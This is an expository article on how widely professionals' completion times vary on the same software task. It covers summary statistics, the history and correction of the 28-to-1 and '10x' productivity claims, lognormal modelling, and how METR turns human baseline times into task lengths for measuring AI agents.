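# How long skilled people take on the same software or research task: individual variation and how to summarise it

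## What is timed, and how a set of times is summarised

Software developers who work separately on the same task take very different amounts of time, even when all of them are professionals. Researchers have measured these differences since 1966, when Grant and Sackman timed twelve experienced programmers on the same two problems. The size of the differences matters to employers, who hire people and plan schedules around expected speed, and to experimenters, who have to separate the effect of a new tool from differences between the people using it. More recently, it has also mattered to artificial intelligence researchers, who use human working times to grade the tasks they give to AI agents (programs that carry out a multi-step job on their own).

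*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial inside a company in which 96 developers worked on the same task, half with AI assistance and half without. Their coding time ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes, with a mean of 104.4, and three developers never finished. These times are comparable only if they cover the same activities and use the same definition of finished.

### Same task, different people

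Completion time is the working time from when a person first sees a task to when their solution is accepted. It excludes breaks but includes reading the instructions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed recordings of 50 attempts by professionals and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 per cent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

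*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that some studies time the task directly while others ask participants how fast they felt, often on a rating scale. Some direct measurements are reported in minutes and others as percentage changes. A reader comparing two such studies can usually tell only whether both found people faster or slower, not by how much.

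Productivity is output divided by effort, so if everyone produces the same output, their productivity differs only because of effort, as Jørgensen explains in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*. A same-task comparison therefore requires that everyone receive the same instructions and tools, and that all solutions meet the same standard for "done". The person, the approach and the day can still vary. With only one timing per person, nobody can tell whether someone is usually slow or was just slow that day.

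The standard for "done" is the hardest of these to keep fixed. In three of the four data sets that Jørgensen analysed, developers who handed in an unacceptable solution had to correct and resubmit it, so their times include the repair. Jørgensen excluded unacceptable solutions from the fourth, which removes some less skilled people from the comparison and narrows the spread. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, gathered work times from 61 experiments and accepted data only where everyone in a group had solved the same task under roughly the same conditions. But Prechelt warns that in most of these experiments some participants saved time, intentionally or not, by producing lower-quality work.

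Letting people choose their own approach can also mean that they do different tasks. Three of Grant and Sackman's twelve programmers wrote in assembly language, which consists of individual processor instructions, instead of the high-level language the experimenters recommended. One could count that choice as part of the difference between people, but Prechelt presumes that most programmers would call writing in assembly a different task.

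The time recorded for a task can depend heavily on when timing starts and what the developer considers finished. *Echoes of AI* (2025) collected 72 completion times on one Java task, most of them under 300 minutes. The longest was 13 hours. That developer reported spending 12 to 16 hours studying current tools and trying out solutions, because Java had changed a good deal since they last used it. Once they had settled on an approach, they took 2 to 4 hours to pass the acceptance test. They then spent another 8 to 12 hours tidying the code, because they had the impression that reviewers would judge it like the work of a hired consultant. These stages total 22 to 32 hours, so the same work could be timed at about 3 hours or about 30, depending on which stages are counted. The recorded 13 hours looks like the coding plus the tidying, without the study time, though the paper describes the breakdown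 only as an estimate.

### What "skilled professional" means

In these studies, "skilled people" means people with a certain occupation and number of years' experience, not people who have proven to be fast. For three of Jørgensen's four data sets, researchers hired developers from software companies in Norway and elsewhere. The fourth, by far the largest with 494 developers, comes from a training course whose participants were mainly professionals. Median experience ranged from four to seven years. Only the smallest group, 16 developers, had to show ability beforehand, through good ratings from earlier clients and a satisfactory trial task. Of 100 professionals hired for one short programming task, only 15 produced an acceptable solution.

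Years of experience are a weak guide to speed. *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023), a study of how developers picture code in space, found that people with more professional experience tended to finish sooner (a correlation of −0.40 between experience and time). But adding experience to a statistical model of the times raised the share of variation explained only from 3.5 to about 10 per cent, and the model was not statistically significant. A sample of skilled professionals can therefore include some very slow people even if they were recruited correctly.

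### Five people on one task

Suppose five developers receive the same task and all deliver an acceptable solution, taking 40, 60, 75, 120 and 400 minutes. Which single figure should represent the time for this task?

The fastest run (the shortest successful time) is 40 minutes. It depends on only one person's time, so the 400 does not affect it.

The median, the middle value when the times are sorted, is 75 minutes. Two people were quicker and two slower. The median would still be 75 whether the slowest person had taken 130 minutes or 4,000. It is also called the 50% quantile, because half of people finish within that time. Likewise, a quarter finish within the 25% quantile and three quarters within the 75% quantile. With only five people, a quantile can fall between two recorded times, so calculating it requires a rule. A common one puts the 25% quantile at 60 minutes and the 75% quantile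 at 120.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(40 + 60 + 75 + 120 + 400) / 5 = 695 / 5 = 139 minutes

Four of the five people beat it. The slowest person contributes 400 of the 695 minutes, more than the other four together.

Times like these are right-skewed, with a longer tail towards large values than small ones. Rummel (2017) describes the same pattern in usability tests, where a few participants often take much longer than the rest, sometimes several times as long.

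### Ratios and logarithms

Ratios are a natural way to compare durations. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, class duration as a "ratio scale" quantity, meaning that it cannot be negative, zero means none of it, and a change of units multiplies every value by the same number. Someone who needs 120 minutes where a colleague needs 60 has taken twice as long, whether the times are given in minutes or hours. The difference of 60 minutes is much less informative by itself, because it would be enormous on a ten-minute job and negligible on a month-long project.

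A logarithm turns ratios into distances. The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise e (about 2.718) to get that number, and its useful property is that multiplication becomes addition: log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b). Every doubling therefore adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from 5 hours to 10. The five times become

3.69, 4.09, 4.32, 4.79 and 5.99.

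The first four people's times span 80 minutes, and the slowest person took 280 minutes longer than the fourth. In logarithms, the first four span 1.10 and the gap to the slowest is 1.20. The slowest person is still well apart from the rest, but the gap is now only slightly larger than the spread among the other four.

The geometric mean is the average taken on this scale and then turned back into a time. The five logarithms add up to 22.88, a fifth of that is 4.576, and e raised to the power 4.576 is about 97 minutes. One can reach the same figure without logarithms, by multiplying the five times together and taking the fifth root:

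(40 × 60 × 75 × 120 × 400)^(1/5) = 8,640,000,000^(1/5) ≈ 97 minutes

To see how far the slowest person moves each figure, one can leave that person out, or let the 400 minutes become 800.

| Summary (minutes) | All five | Without the 400 | 800 in place of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest run | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Median | 75 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 97 | 68 | 112 |
| Arithmetic mean | 139 | 74 | 219 |

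The slowest developer accounts for nearly all the difference between the median (75 minutes), the geometric mean (97) and the arithmetic mean (139). Without that person, the three lie within seven minutes of each other. Doubling the slowest time adds 80 minutes to the arithmetic mean but multiplies the geometric mean by only 1.15, the fifth root of two. Halving the quickest time, from 40 minutes to 20, divides the geometric mean by the same factor, bringing it to about 85 minutes, but lowers the arithmetic mean by only 4 minutes.

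### Log spread and the lognormal distribution

A measure of the centre does not show how much people's times varied. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is 149 minutes for the five times. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, object to describing skewed data as the mean plus or minus the standard deviation. The example supports their objection, because 139 plus or minus 149 gives a range from −10 to 288 minutes, and a task cannot take negative time.

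The log spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the times, avoids this. The five logarithms differ from their average of 4.576 by −0.89, −0.48, −0.26, 0.21 and 1.42, and the squares of these differences add up to 3.13. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of people, as is usual for a sample) gives 0.78, and the square root of that is σ ≈ 0.885. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of an extreme time but does not remove it. The slowest person accounts for almost two thirds of the sum of squares, and without that person σ would be 0.46.

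Raising e to the power σ turns the log spread into a factor, here 2.42. Limpert and Stahel recommend a range found by dividing and multiplying by this factor instead of subtracting and adding, so it can never go below zero. Here the range runs from about 40 minutes (97 divided by 2.42) to about 235 minutes (97 times 2.42).

This range covers roughly two thirds of all values if the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The median and geometric mean of a lognormal distribution are equal, so Motulsky and colleagues treat the geometric mean of a sample as an estimate of the population median. The arithmetic mean of the distribution is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2). With a geometric mean of 97 minutes and σ = 0.885, that factor is 1.48 and the arithmetic mean would be about 144 minutes, close to the 139 in the example. The sample median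 of 75 fits less well, which is unsurprising with only five people. Five times are also too few to show whether the population is lognormal, because small samples often pass tests for both normal and lognormal distributions, as Motulsky and colleagues point out.

### Why anyone needs a single number

For many purposes one could publish all five times, but METR, the organisation that evaluates AI systems and produced Kwa and colleagues' study, needs one number per task. It pays professionals to attempt tasks that it also gives to AI agents. Each timed human attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. METR then assigns the task a single human time, called the task length, which is usually the geometric mean of the successful baselines.

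With a length for each task and a record of which tasks an agent solved, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for the agent's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task length, and h and β are chosen to best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. On longer tasks the predicted chance is lower, and β sets how quickly it falls. Because the formula uses log t rather than t, a step from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as a step from 5 hours to 10.

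An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long people take on a task, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Because t takes only one value per task, the choice of summary directly affects the result. The five-person task would enter the fit as 97 minutes under METR's rule, 75 minutes with the median, and 139 minutes with the ordinary average.

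## How wide the spread is: the 28-to-1 claim and its correction

The more people's times vary, the more the choice of summary matters. For decades, the most quoted measure of this variation was 28 to 1, the ratio between the slowest programmer (170 hours) and the fastest (6 hours) in Grant and Sackman's 1966 experiment. But those two people worked under different conditions and in different programming languages, and a ratio between extremes gets larger as more people take part. Better measures of the same kind of work show that the slower half of a group takes about twice as long as the faster half.

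### The 1966 experiment

Grant and Sackman ran their experiment to find out whether programmers debug faster online or offline, not to study differences between people. They worked at the System Development Corporation in California, and the US Defense Department's research agency funded the work. Online programmers typed at a terminal connected to a shared computer, which answered at once, while offline programmers handed in a job and waited for the results. In 1968, Sackman, Erikson and Grant summarised this experiment and a smaller one on nine trainees for a wide readership in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*.

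The twelve professionals had seven years' experience on average, and each wrote and debugged two programs, Algebra and Maze. Algebra had to read equations typed at a terminal, work out the value of the unknown and catch certain typing errors. Maze had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. Six people debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. In the offline condition, programmers gave written instructions to a member of staff, who returned the results after two hours. Most offline systems of the time were slower, but most participants still complained about the wait.

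The clock for debugging started when a program first compiled without serious errors and stopped when it correctly handled a set of test inputs that was the same for everyone. Staff watched the programmers, compared their own notes with each person's daily log, and settled disagreements by interview. The timekeeping was careful, but it doesn't give total completion time, because the researchers recorded coding separately. Each person also debugged a program they had just written, so someone who wrote clean code had less debugging to do. The offline hours included time spent waiting for runs, so a programmer who needed ten runs could spend up to 20 hours waiting.

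Debugging went faster online, but Sackman and colleagues thought the spread between people was more important in practice. Debugging times ranged from 6 to 170 hours for Algebra and from 1 to 26 hours for Maze. In coding, the slowest person took 16 times as long as the fastest on Algebra and 25 times as long on Maze. Sackman and colleagues wrote that a poor performer could use 5, 10 or 20 times as much time or money as a good one, and they recommended developing tests to weed out such people.

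Later accounts differ on which program the 28:1 ratio belongs to. Prechelt's 1999 report attributes it to Maze in the text but to Algebra in the table. The table matches the 1968 article, where the times for Algebra are 170 and 6 hours and the ratio for Maze is 26:1.

### From 28 to 14, 9.5, 5 and 4

The first criticism appeared in 1967, in the same journal issue as Grant and Sackman's full article. Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* mainly addressed the comparison between online and offline work. He argued that the standard deviations were so large, and the sample so small, that the numbers could serve only as rough indications. For example, the group that debugged Algebra online averaged 34.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 30.5.

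Lampson also thought the online system was a bad example of its kind. To change one line, a programmer had to edit the text and then recompile the entire program, which took about ten minutes. On the better systems of the day, it took about ten seconds. Lampson raised this to explain why the online times were a poor guide to other systems, but it is also relevant to the spread between people, since a programmer who made many mistakes had to spend those ten minutes many times.

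Lampson did not dispute that programmers differ widely in ability. When Grant and Sackman suggested that companies could save a great deal by identifying low performers and moving them to other positions, he replied that every supervisor of programmers already knew this, and that the difficulty was the shortage of good programmers to replace the low performers.

The 1968 summary left out the individual timings, so most readers saw only the extremes. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey went back to the original data and identified the two programmers behind the ratio. The one who took 170 hours wrote Algebra in machine language and debugged it offline. The one who took 6 hours used JTS, the recommended high-level language, and worked online. The 28:1 ratio therefore combines the difference between the two people with the effects of using different languages and of working online or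 offline.

Dickey found other imbalances. One of the nine people who used JTS had to learn it for the experiment, and one group had 4.6 times as much experience with time-sharing as the other. After allowing for language, system and prior knowledge, he attributed a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves. Even that range seems to depend heavily on one programmer, who had three years' experience but took five times as long to debug as six of the other seven who already knew JTS.

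By then the larger figure had circulated for over a decade. A panelist mentioned the ranges at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968. Dickey traced them from there to the trade press and then to textbooks, where authors used them as proof that even highly experienced programmers differ by a factor of ten or more. He concluded that much of what the profession believed about the unpredictability of programmers came from a single experiment that had reached readers by several routes.

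Prechelt made a simpler correction than Dickey, comparing people only with others who had worked under the same condition. This reduced the largest ratio for debugging Algebra to 14:1, and leaving out those who had programmed in assembly language reduced it to 9.5:1. Jørgensen also reanalysed the data and found an average ratio of 4:1 in groups of four or five people who had solved the same task in the same environment.

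The same experiment has produced corrected ratios of 14, 9.5, 5 and 4. They differ partly because Prechelt reports the group with the widest range, whereas Jørgensen averages over groups. Part of the difference also comes from comparing fewer people, which lowers the ratio between slowest and fastest whether or not the people left out were unusual.

### Why the slowest/fastest ratio depends on group size

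Adding a person to a group can raise the longest time or lower the shortest, but it can never bring the two closer together. The slowest/fastest ratio can therefore only stay the same or grow as people join. If times follow a lognormal distribution, its typical size is

slowest / fastest ≈ e^(σ × d)

where σ is the log spread and d is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the largest and smallest of n normally distributed values. Statistical tables give d as 2.53 for 6 people, 3.26 for 12 and 5.02 for 100. With a log spread of 0.78, which is about what METR finds among the people who attempt its tasks, the ratio is typically about 7 for 6 people, 13 for 12 and 50 for 100. A researcher who recruited 100 programmers would report a spread seven times as dramatic as one who recruited 6 from the same population.

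This explains much of the drop from 28 to 14. A log spread of 1.02 typically gives a ratio of about 28:1 among twelve people and about 13:1 among six. Splitting the programmers into two groups of six would therefore have roughly halved the ratio even if online and offline work had taken equally long. Prechelt is right to keep the conditions apart, but the halving does not measure how much they mattered.

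Prechelt proposes measures that do not have this problem. SF50, a slow/fast ratio, is the median time of the slower half of the group divided by the median time of the faster half, which is the same as the 75% quantile divided by the 25% quantile. SF25 does the same with the slowest and fastest quarters, so it is the 87.5% quantile divided by the 12.5% quantile. The old slowest/fastest ratio is SF0 in this notation. Prechelt also uses the standard deviation divided by the mean, which does not grow systematically with group size, though a single extreme time can still change it a lot.

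For the five developers in the earlier example, who took 40, 60, 75, 120 and 400 minutes, the slowest/fastest ratio is 10. SF50 is 120 divided by 60, or 2. SF25 is about 5.2, because in a group of five each quantile it uses falls between the most extreme time and the next one. The standard deviation is 1.07 times the mean. If the slowest developer had taken 800 minutes, the slowest/fastest ratio would be 20, SF25 would be 9.2 and the standard deviation would be 1.49 times the mean, but SF50 would still be 2. According to Prechelt, the two extreme people stop directly influencing SF25 only in groups of nine or more.

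For lognormal times, all of these measures follow from the log spread:

SF50 = e^(1.35σ)

SF25 = e^(2.30σ)

standard deviation / mean = √(e^(σ²) − 1)

The 1.35 comes from the normal curve, whose 25% and 75% points are each 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so they are 1.35 standard deviations apart. The 12.5% and 87.5% points are each 1.15 from the middle, which gives the 2.30. Readers can use these formulas to compare studies that report different measures.

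| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.78 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| SF25 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Standard deviation / mean | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| Slowest/fastest, 6 people | 3.5 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Slowest/fastest, 12 people | 5.1 | 13 | 26 |
| Slowest/fastest, 100 people | 12 | 50 | 150 |

Prechelt calculated his ratios for each of the four tasks in the 1966 experiment, using whichever group, online or offline, varied more. The first row shows the ratios that Grant and Sackman published for both groups together.

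| | Coding Algebra | Coding Maze | Debugging Algebra | Debugging Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ratio, 12 people | 16 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Slowest/fastest, 6 people | 12.6 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| SF25 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| SF50 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The slower half took between 2.4 and 7.2 times as long as the faster half. For debugging Algebra, the task behind the 28:1 claim, the ratio was 3.3. The four SF50 values convert, using the formula above, to log spreads between about 0.65 and 1.5, a wide range for the same twelve people. Groups of six are too small to measure spread precisely, even with a robust measure. Prechelt's plot of the individual times shows that the high slowest/fastest ratios usually come from one very slow person.

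### Sixty-one tasks instead of two

Prechelt was surprised that people were still quoting a twelve-person experiment more than thirty years later. He asked 17 researchers for their data and combined what they sent with data from published tables and his own group's experiments. The collection contains 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks. The times fall into 137 groups, with 11 members on average and 38 at most. Prechelt ignored the 14 groups with fewer than five members.

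Slowest/fastest ratios of 12 to 14 or more occur in this collection but are not typical, and ratios above 10 are rare outside programming tasks. Prechelt puts the typical SF25 at 2 to 3 and the typical SF50 at about 2, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Under a lognormal distribution, most of these figures agree well. An SF50 of 2 implies a log spread of 0.51, a standard deviation of half the mean implies 0.47, and an SF25 of 3 implies 0.48, but an SF25 of 2 implies only 0.30.

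Jørgensen, however, cites the same report for an SF25 of around 5:1, pointing to the plot of the individual groups. Prechelt reads that plot as showing 2 to 3, and this lower figure is better supported. He calls the 1966 values of 4 to 8 unusual compared with the others, and concludes that the ratio rarely exceeds 4, even for the kinds of task that vary most. Three groups are too high to fit on the plot (10.9 and 12 for programming, 11.4 for testing and debugging), but they are exceptions. A typical SF25 of 5 would also imply an SF50 of about 2.6, but Prechelt finds that SF50 is usually below 2 outside programming.

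The spread clearly depends on the kind of task. It is widest for programming, in which Prechelt includes design and coding, followed by testing and debugging. People differ less when they modify an existing program or answer questions about one. They differ least in reviews, where they read a document or code to look for defects. A reviewer can declare the job finished at almost any moment, and in some of the experiments reviewers had a recommended reading speed. Prechelt suspects that differences in reviewers' ability show up mostly in how many defects they find, and much less in how long they take.

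Prechelt plotted SF50 against average work time and found no tendency for longer tasks to spread people out more. If anything, the ratio fell slightly as tasks got longer. The 1966 tasks did take longer than most of the others and had unusually high ratios, but Prechelt's preferred explanation for those ratios is education. Programmers of that period had come to the job by very different routes, while most participants in the later experiments were computer science students who had taken similar courses.

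The same explanation is a reason to be careful with the pooled figures. A company's programmers have more varied backgrounds than a class of students, so Prechelt thinks his data may understate the spread in practice. Some participants also worked in one room, where seeing others finish may have made the slow ones hurry. However, many people timed themselves, and errors in their records would tend to increase the spread. The uneven quality of the solutions could distort it in either direction, depending on whether careless people were otherwise fast or slow. Prechelt defends including such data by arguing that programmers in real companies also trade quality for time.

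Even a ratio of two is large compared with the effects that most experiments try to measure. Prechelt compared groups that had done the same task with different tools or methods, and corrected for chance differences between small groups. In half of the experiments, the effect on average work time was 14 per cent or less. A researcher testing a new tool is therefore typically looking for a difference of about 14 per cent among people who easily differ by 100 per cent. Even with groups of twelve or more, statistical tests in Prechelt's collection had, on average, less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

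### Professionals in their own offices

DeMarco and Lister's 1985 field study is the best check on whether students make the spread look too small. They gave one programming task to 166 professional developers, who did it in their usual offices during working hours. Prechelt counts 35 organisations in the study and calculates an SF50 of 1.9, which corresponds to a log spread of 0.48. This is almost exactly his typical figure for the pooled data, even though the developers were professionals working with the usual interruptions.

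McConnell, in *Origins of 10X*, reports that the slowest developer to finish took 5.6 times as long as the fastest, and that about 10 per cent did not finish. With a log spread of 0.48 and about 150 finishers, a lognormal distribution would typically give a larger ratio, about 12. The missing tenth probably explains part of the difference, because people who give up or run out of time would presumably have had some of the longest times. Leaving them out also affects SF50, but much less than it affects the ratio between extremes. In a later account of the same exercise, with more than 600 developers from 92 companies, the best outperformed the worst by 10 to 1. A larger group would be expected to produce a larger ratio, so the two results do not show that developers had become more unequal.

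DeMarco and Lister examined whether the workplace could explain why people differed. Developers entered in pairs from the same company but worked without communicating. Colleagues performed at roughly the same level, while the differences between companies were very large. Among the best performers, 62 per cent said that their workspace was sufficiently private and 38 per cent said that people often interrupted them needlessly. Among the worst, the figures were 19 and 76 per cent. Experience and pay did not distinguish the top companies.

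If quiet offices make people faster, then some of the 1.9 is due to the building rather than the developer. But the same pattern could arise if good programmers gather in certain companies, which can then afford better offices or take more care over them. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, an article from McConnell's consulting company, interprets the study in this second way. (It gives the number of organisations as 18, citing DeMarco and Lister's later book.) Comparing existing workplaces cannot separate the two explanations. That would require moving people between offices, or at least timing them before and after a move.

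In either case, the professionals in this study did the same task under different working conditions. The study's SF50 measures how much professionals differ in their own workplaces, which is what a manager planning a schedule across several companies would want to know. It probably overstates how much they would differ if they all worked in one quiet room.

### The dispute over "10x"

Instead of the 28:1 ratio, people now mostly cite the "10x" claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others, though they do not always say which others. The Construx article describes tenfold differences in productivity and quality between programmers with the same level of experience. It acknowledges the flaws of the 1966 experiment but maintains that the data still show more than a tenfold difference after allowing for them, and it lists eight later publications as confirmation.

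In 2010 Bossavit went through such a list in *Fact and folklore in software engineering* and accused McConnell of using citations to make an unsupported opinion look scientific. He has since withdrawn the article in favour of a book with a better version of the critique. He argued that nobody had demonstrated the tenfold difference and that no useful hiring method had come out of it, but he did not claim that programmers are all alike.

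McConnell answered study by study. Some of the evidence he cites does come from people timed on a common task. Curtis timed 60 programmers on debugging in 1981 and wrote that claims of order-of-magnitude differences seemed justified. McConnell argues that DeMarco and Lister's ratio of 5.6 leaves out the developers who never finished, and that the difference between the best programmer and one who never delivers is in effect infinite.

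Much of the rest measures something other than individual differences on the same task. A 1987 article by Card shows productivity ranging from 0.9 to 7.9 on large projects (a ratio of 8.8) and from 0.5 to 10.8 on small ones (a ratio of 21.6). These people worked on different software, so the ratios partly reflect differences between the jobs. The 1989 article on the list uses the same data set, so it isn't independent evidence. A 1986 survey on the list, by Curtis and colleagues, cites ratios of 28:1 and 23:1, and the first is presumably the Grant and Sackman figure again. The two entries from Boehm concern a model for estimating project costs, in which weak and strong teams differ by factors of about 4 to 5.

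McConnell concludes that specific differences run from about 5:1 to 25:1 and that the evidence as a whole is conclusive. He also argues that workplace interruptions make DeMarco and Lister's results more credible, because real programmers have to put up with them. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the conditions were poorly controlled, but it does not establish how much of the difference is due to the programmers. His statement that no study contradicts the claim is harder to accept, because Prechelt's report, available since 1999, found ratios above 10 to be rare in most kinds of work. Even the 1966 Algebra timings give 9.5:1 when the assembly programmers are left out, slightly under the tenfold difference that McConnell says remains after the correction.

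Bossavit's later argument is more persuasive than the accusation about citations. In *The Making of Myths*, he says the claim is too vague to be true or false, because its supporters disagree on whether they are comparing the top programmer with the average one or with the worst. He also describes how such claims gain strength by repetition. An authority says something informally, later authors cite it as research, and the next generation counts those citations as separate studies. The history Dickey traced for the 28:1 ratio fits this description closely.

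The numbers are not hard to reconcile once it is clear who is being compared. "10x" can mean the difference between the fastest and slowest people in a group. With a log spread of 0.5, which fits Prechelt's pooled data, a group of nearly 60 people would typically show a tenfold difference. With METR's 0.78, nine people would be enough. A tenfold difference of this kind is ordinary in a medium-sized company, and it depends as much on the company's size as on its programmers.

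Now suppose the tenfold claim compares one person with the median. If times are lognormal with a log spread of 0.5, only about one person in half a million would be ten times as fast as the median. With a log spread of 0.78 it would be about one in 630, and with 1.0 about one in 90. Nobody has enough timings to know whether the lognormal curve holds so far from the centre, so the first figure shows little more than that such people would be very rare. Still, within the range of spreads that researchers have measured, they go from practically nonexistent to fairly common. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), which draws on Prechelt's later work, compares the 90th percentile with the 50th, gets a ratio of 3.7, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, not ten times. That ratio implies a log spread of about 1.0, twice that of the pooled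 data, so even "four times" is a high estimate for many kinds of task. With a log spread of 0.5 the ratio would be 1.9.

Comparing total output can also give a ratio of ten to one. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who maintained one application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77 per cent of the tasks, or about ten times as many per person as the others. However, not all the programmers worked on the system full time, and they did not all do the same tasks. Someone who worked on it for one year would complete fewer tasks than an equally fast programmer who stayed for twelve.

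Prechelt (2019) returned to the question after twenty years in *The Mythical 10x Programmer* and wrote that the answer depends "to a shocking degree" on what one means by it. For example, it depends on whether one counts the people who never finish. The Construx article points out that researchers usually drop them from the data, while an employer has to wait for them or give the work to someone else. SF50 is a ratio of completion times, so it leaves them out. It therefore understates an employer's risk in assigning a task to an unknown developer, even if it accurately describes the people who finish.

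## Why a few people take much longer: the shape of the distribution

In timings of software work, slow people nearly always lie farther from the middle than fast people do. SF50 and the log spread do not show this, because they measure only how far apart people are. Several mechanisms could cause the asymmetry, and they would produce different numbers of very slow people.

### Zero, wrong turns and multiplication

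The simplest explanation is that, as Prechelt points out, a person can take an arbitrarily long time over a task but not an arbitrarily short one. If most people need an hour, nobody can finish more than an hour sooner, but someone who gets stuck can take a week longer. This lower limit affects the shape of the distribution only if some people come near it. Adult heights can't fall below zero either, but they are almost symmetric. Working times vary much more relative to their mean. With a standard deviation of half the mean, which Prechelt found typical, a normal distribution would give about one person in 44 a negative time.

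Wrong turns can put people in the long tail. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without wrong turns, each wrong turn adds 30 minutes, and there is always a 50 per cent chance of another before the end. Half of the people finish in 60 minutes, a quarter in 90 and an eighth in 120, while one in 32 needs at least 210. From 60 minutes on, the number still working halves every 30 minutes, which is called an exponential tail. The delays in this example add up rather than multiply, so right-skewed times alone are not evidence that the causes multiply.

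A developer who has never seen the code will probably take more wrong turns than one who knows it, and also need longer to notice and undo each one. If both the number of wrong turns and the time lost to each double, the total delay quadruples.

A task with a typical time of 60 minutes and three factors can show the effect of multiplication. The factors are skill, familiarity with the tools, and luck with the first approach. Each is equally likely to divide the time by 1.5 or multiply it by 1.5, independently of the others. The eight equally likely combinations give only four different times.

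| Factors against the person | Combinations | Time (minutes) | Time plus 20 minutes' reading | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 | 38 | 3.4 |
| One | 3 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Two | 3 | 90 | 110 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1 | 203 | 223 | 0.30 |

Someone with every factor in their favour takes 42 minutes less than the typical 60, while someone with every factor against them takes 143 minutes more. Yet each time in the third column is 2.25 times the one before, so the logarithms of the times are evenly spaced and symmetric. If each factor had added or removed 15 minutes instead, the four times would have been 15, 45, 75 and 105 minutes, with no skew.

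With more factors, the gaps between the possible times fill in. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal, provided no single one dominates. A product of many factors is therefore approximately lognormal. *Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (2018) uses the same theorem to explain why the times people take to answer test questions should be roughly lognormal.

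The log spread in the example is 0.70, close to METR's 0.78. Ten factors could produce the same spread if each multiplied or divided the time by only 1.25, so a large difference between two developers need not have a single large cause. If the factors tend to occur together, for instance because skilled people also know the tools, extreme times become more common and the spread grows.

### Reading time and time limits

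Real timings include parts that hardly depend on these factors. Suppose everyone in the example needs another 20 minutes to read the instructions. The slowest person now takes 5.9 times as long as the fastest instead of 11.4 times, and the log spread falls from 0.70 to 0.52. The added time also shrinks the ratios between the fast people's times more than those between the slow people's. Successive times now differ by factors of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, so even their logarithms are skewed to the right. This effect should be strongest on short tasks, where Kwa and colleagues saw instructions and submission take up much of the time.

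A time limit does the opposite. If the organisers in the example stop everyone after two hours and discard unfinished attempts, they lose the 203-minute combination and the geometric mean drops from 60 to 50 minutes. The logarithms of the remaining times are skewed to the left.

Something like this happened in the timings for HCAST, a collection of software tasks that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, baseliners were allowed, and even had an incentive, to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and they generally had to stop at about eight hours. METR (2026) explains that it leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Survival analysis would instead treat a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five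 hours. METR expects that this would increase its estimates of task length.

The recorded tail is therefore probably shorter than the real one. Reading time and time limits also skew the logarithms in opposite directions, so data affected by both could look lognormal by accident.

### What Prechelt's work times look like

Prechelt tested whether the times in each group of his collection fit a normal distribution by calculating the SF25 that a normal distribution with the group's mean and standard deviation would give. It was almost always higher than the actual SF25, often much higher. For example, when the standard deviation is half the mean, a normal distribution gives an SF25 of 3.7 because it puts the fastest people too close to zero. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 3.0, which is closer to the 2 to 3 that Prechelt observed.

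The shape of the distribution is hard to judge from a single group, even a fairly large one. Of four groups with 36 to 38 people each, two looked roughly normal, one had too many long times for a normal distribution, and one seemed to have two peaks. Prechelt warns that samples of this size can look odd even when they come from a normal distribution. In another experiment, two groups of 27 both had long right tails, and one may also have had a second peak. He suggests that people may have used two different methods, each with normally distributed times but with a higher average for the less suitable one. Such a mixture can also be skewed to the right, even if no factors multiply together.

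Prechelt divided each time by its group's average and pooled the results by type of task. He calculated the skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a longer right tail. It ranged from 1.25 for modifying programs to 1.95 for testing and debugging, except for reviews, where it was slightly negative or close to zero. This fits the wrong-turns explanation, because a reviewer who loses time can stop, while a programmer has to continue until the code works.

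A lognormal distribution would produce this much skewness. If c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, its skewness is

3c + c³

which is about 1.6 for Prechelt's typical c of 0.5. But other distributions come close. The gamma distribution, which describes the total time for several steps of random length, has a skewness of 2c, or 1.0 in this case. Prechelt's 90 per cent confidence interval for program modification runs from 0.86 to 1.64 and so includes both. To tell such curves apart, one needs many more people on the same task.

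### Jørgensen's 21 tasks

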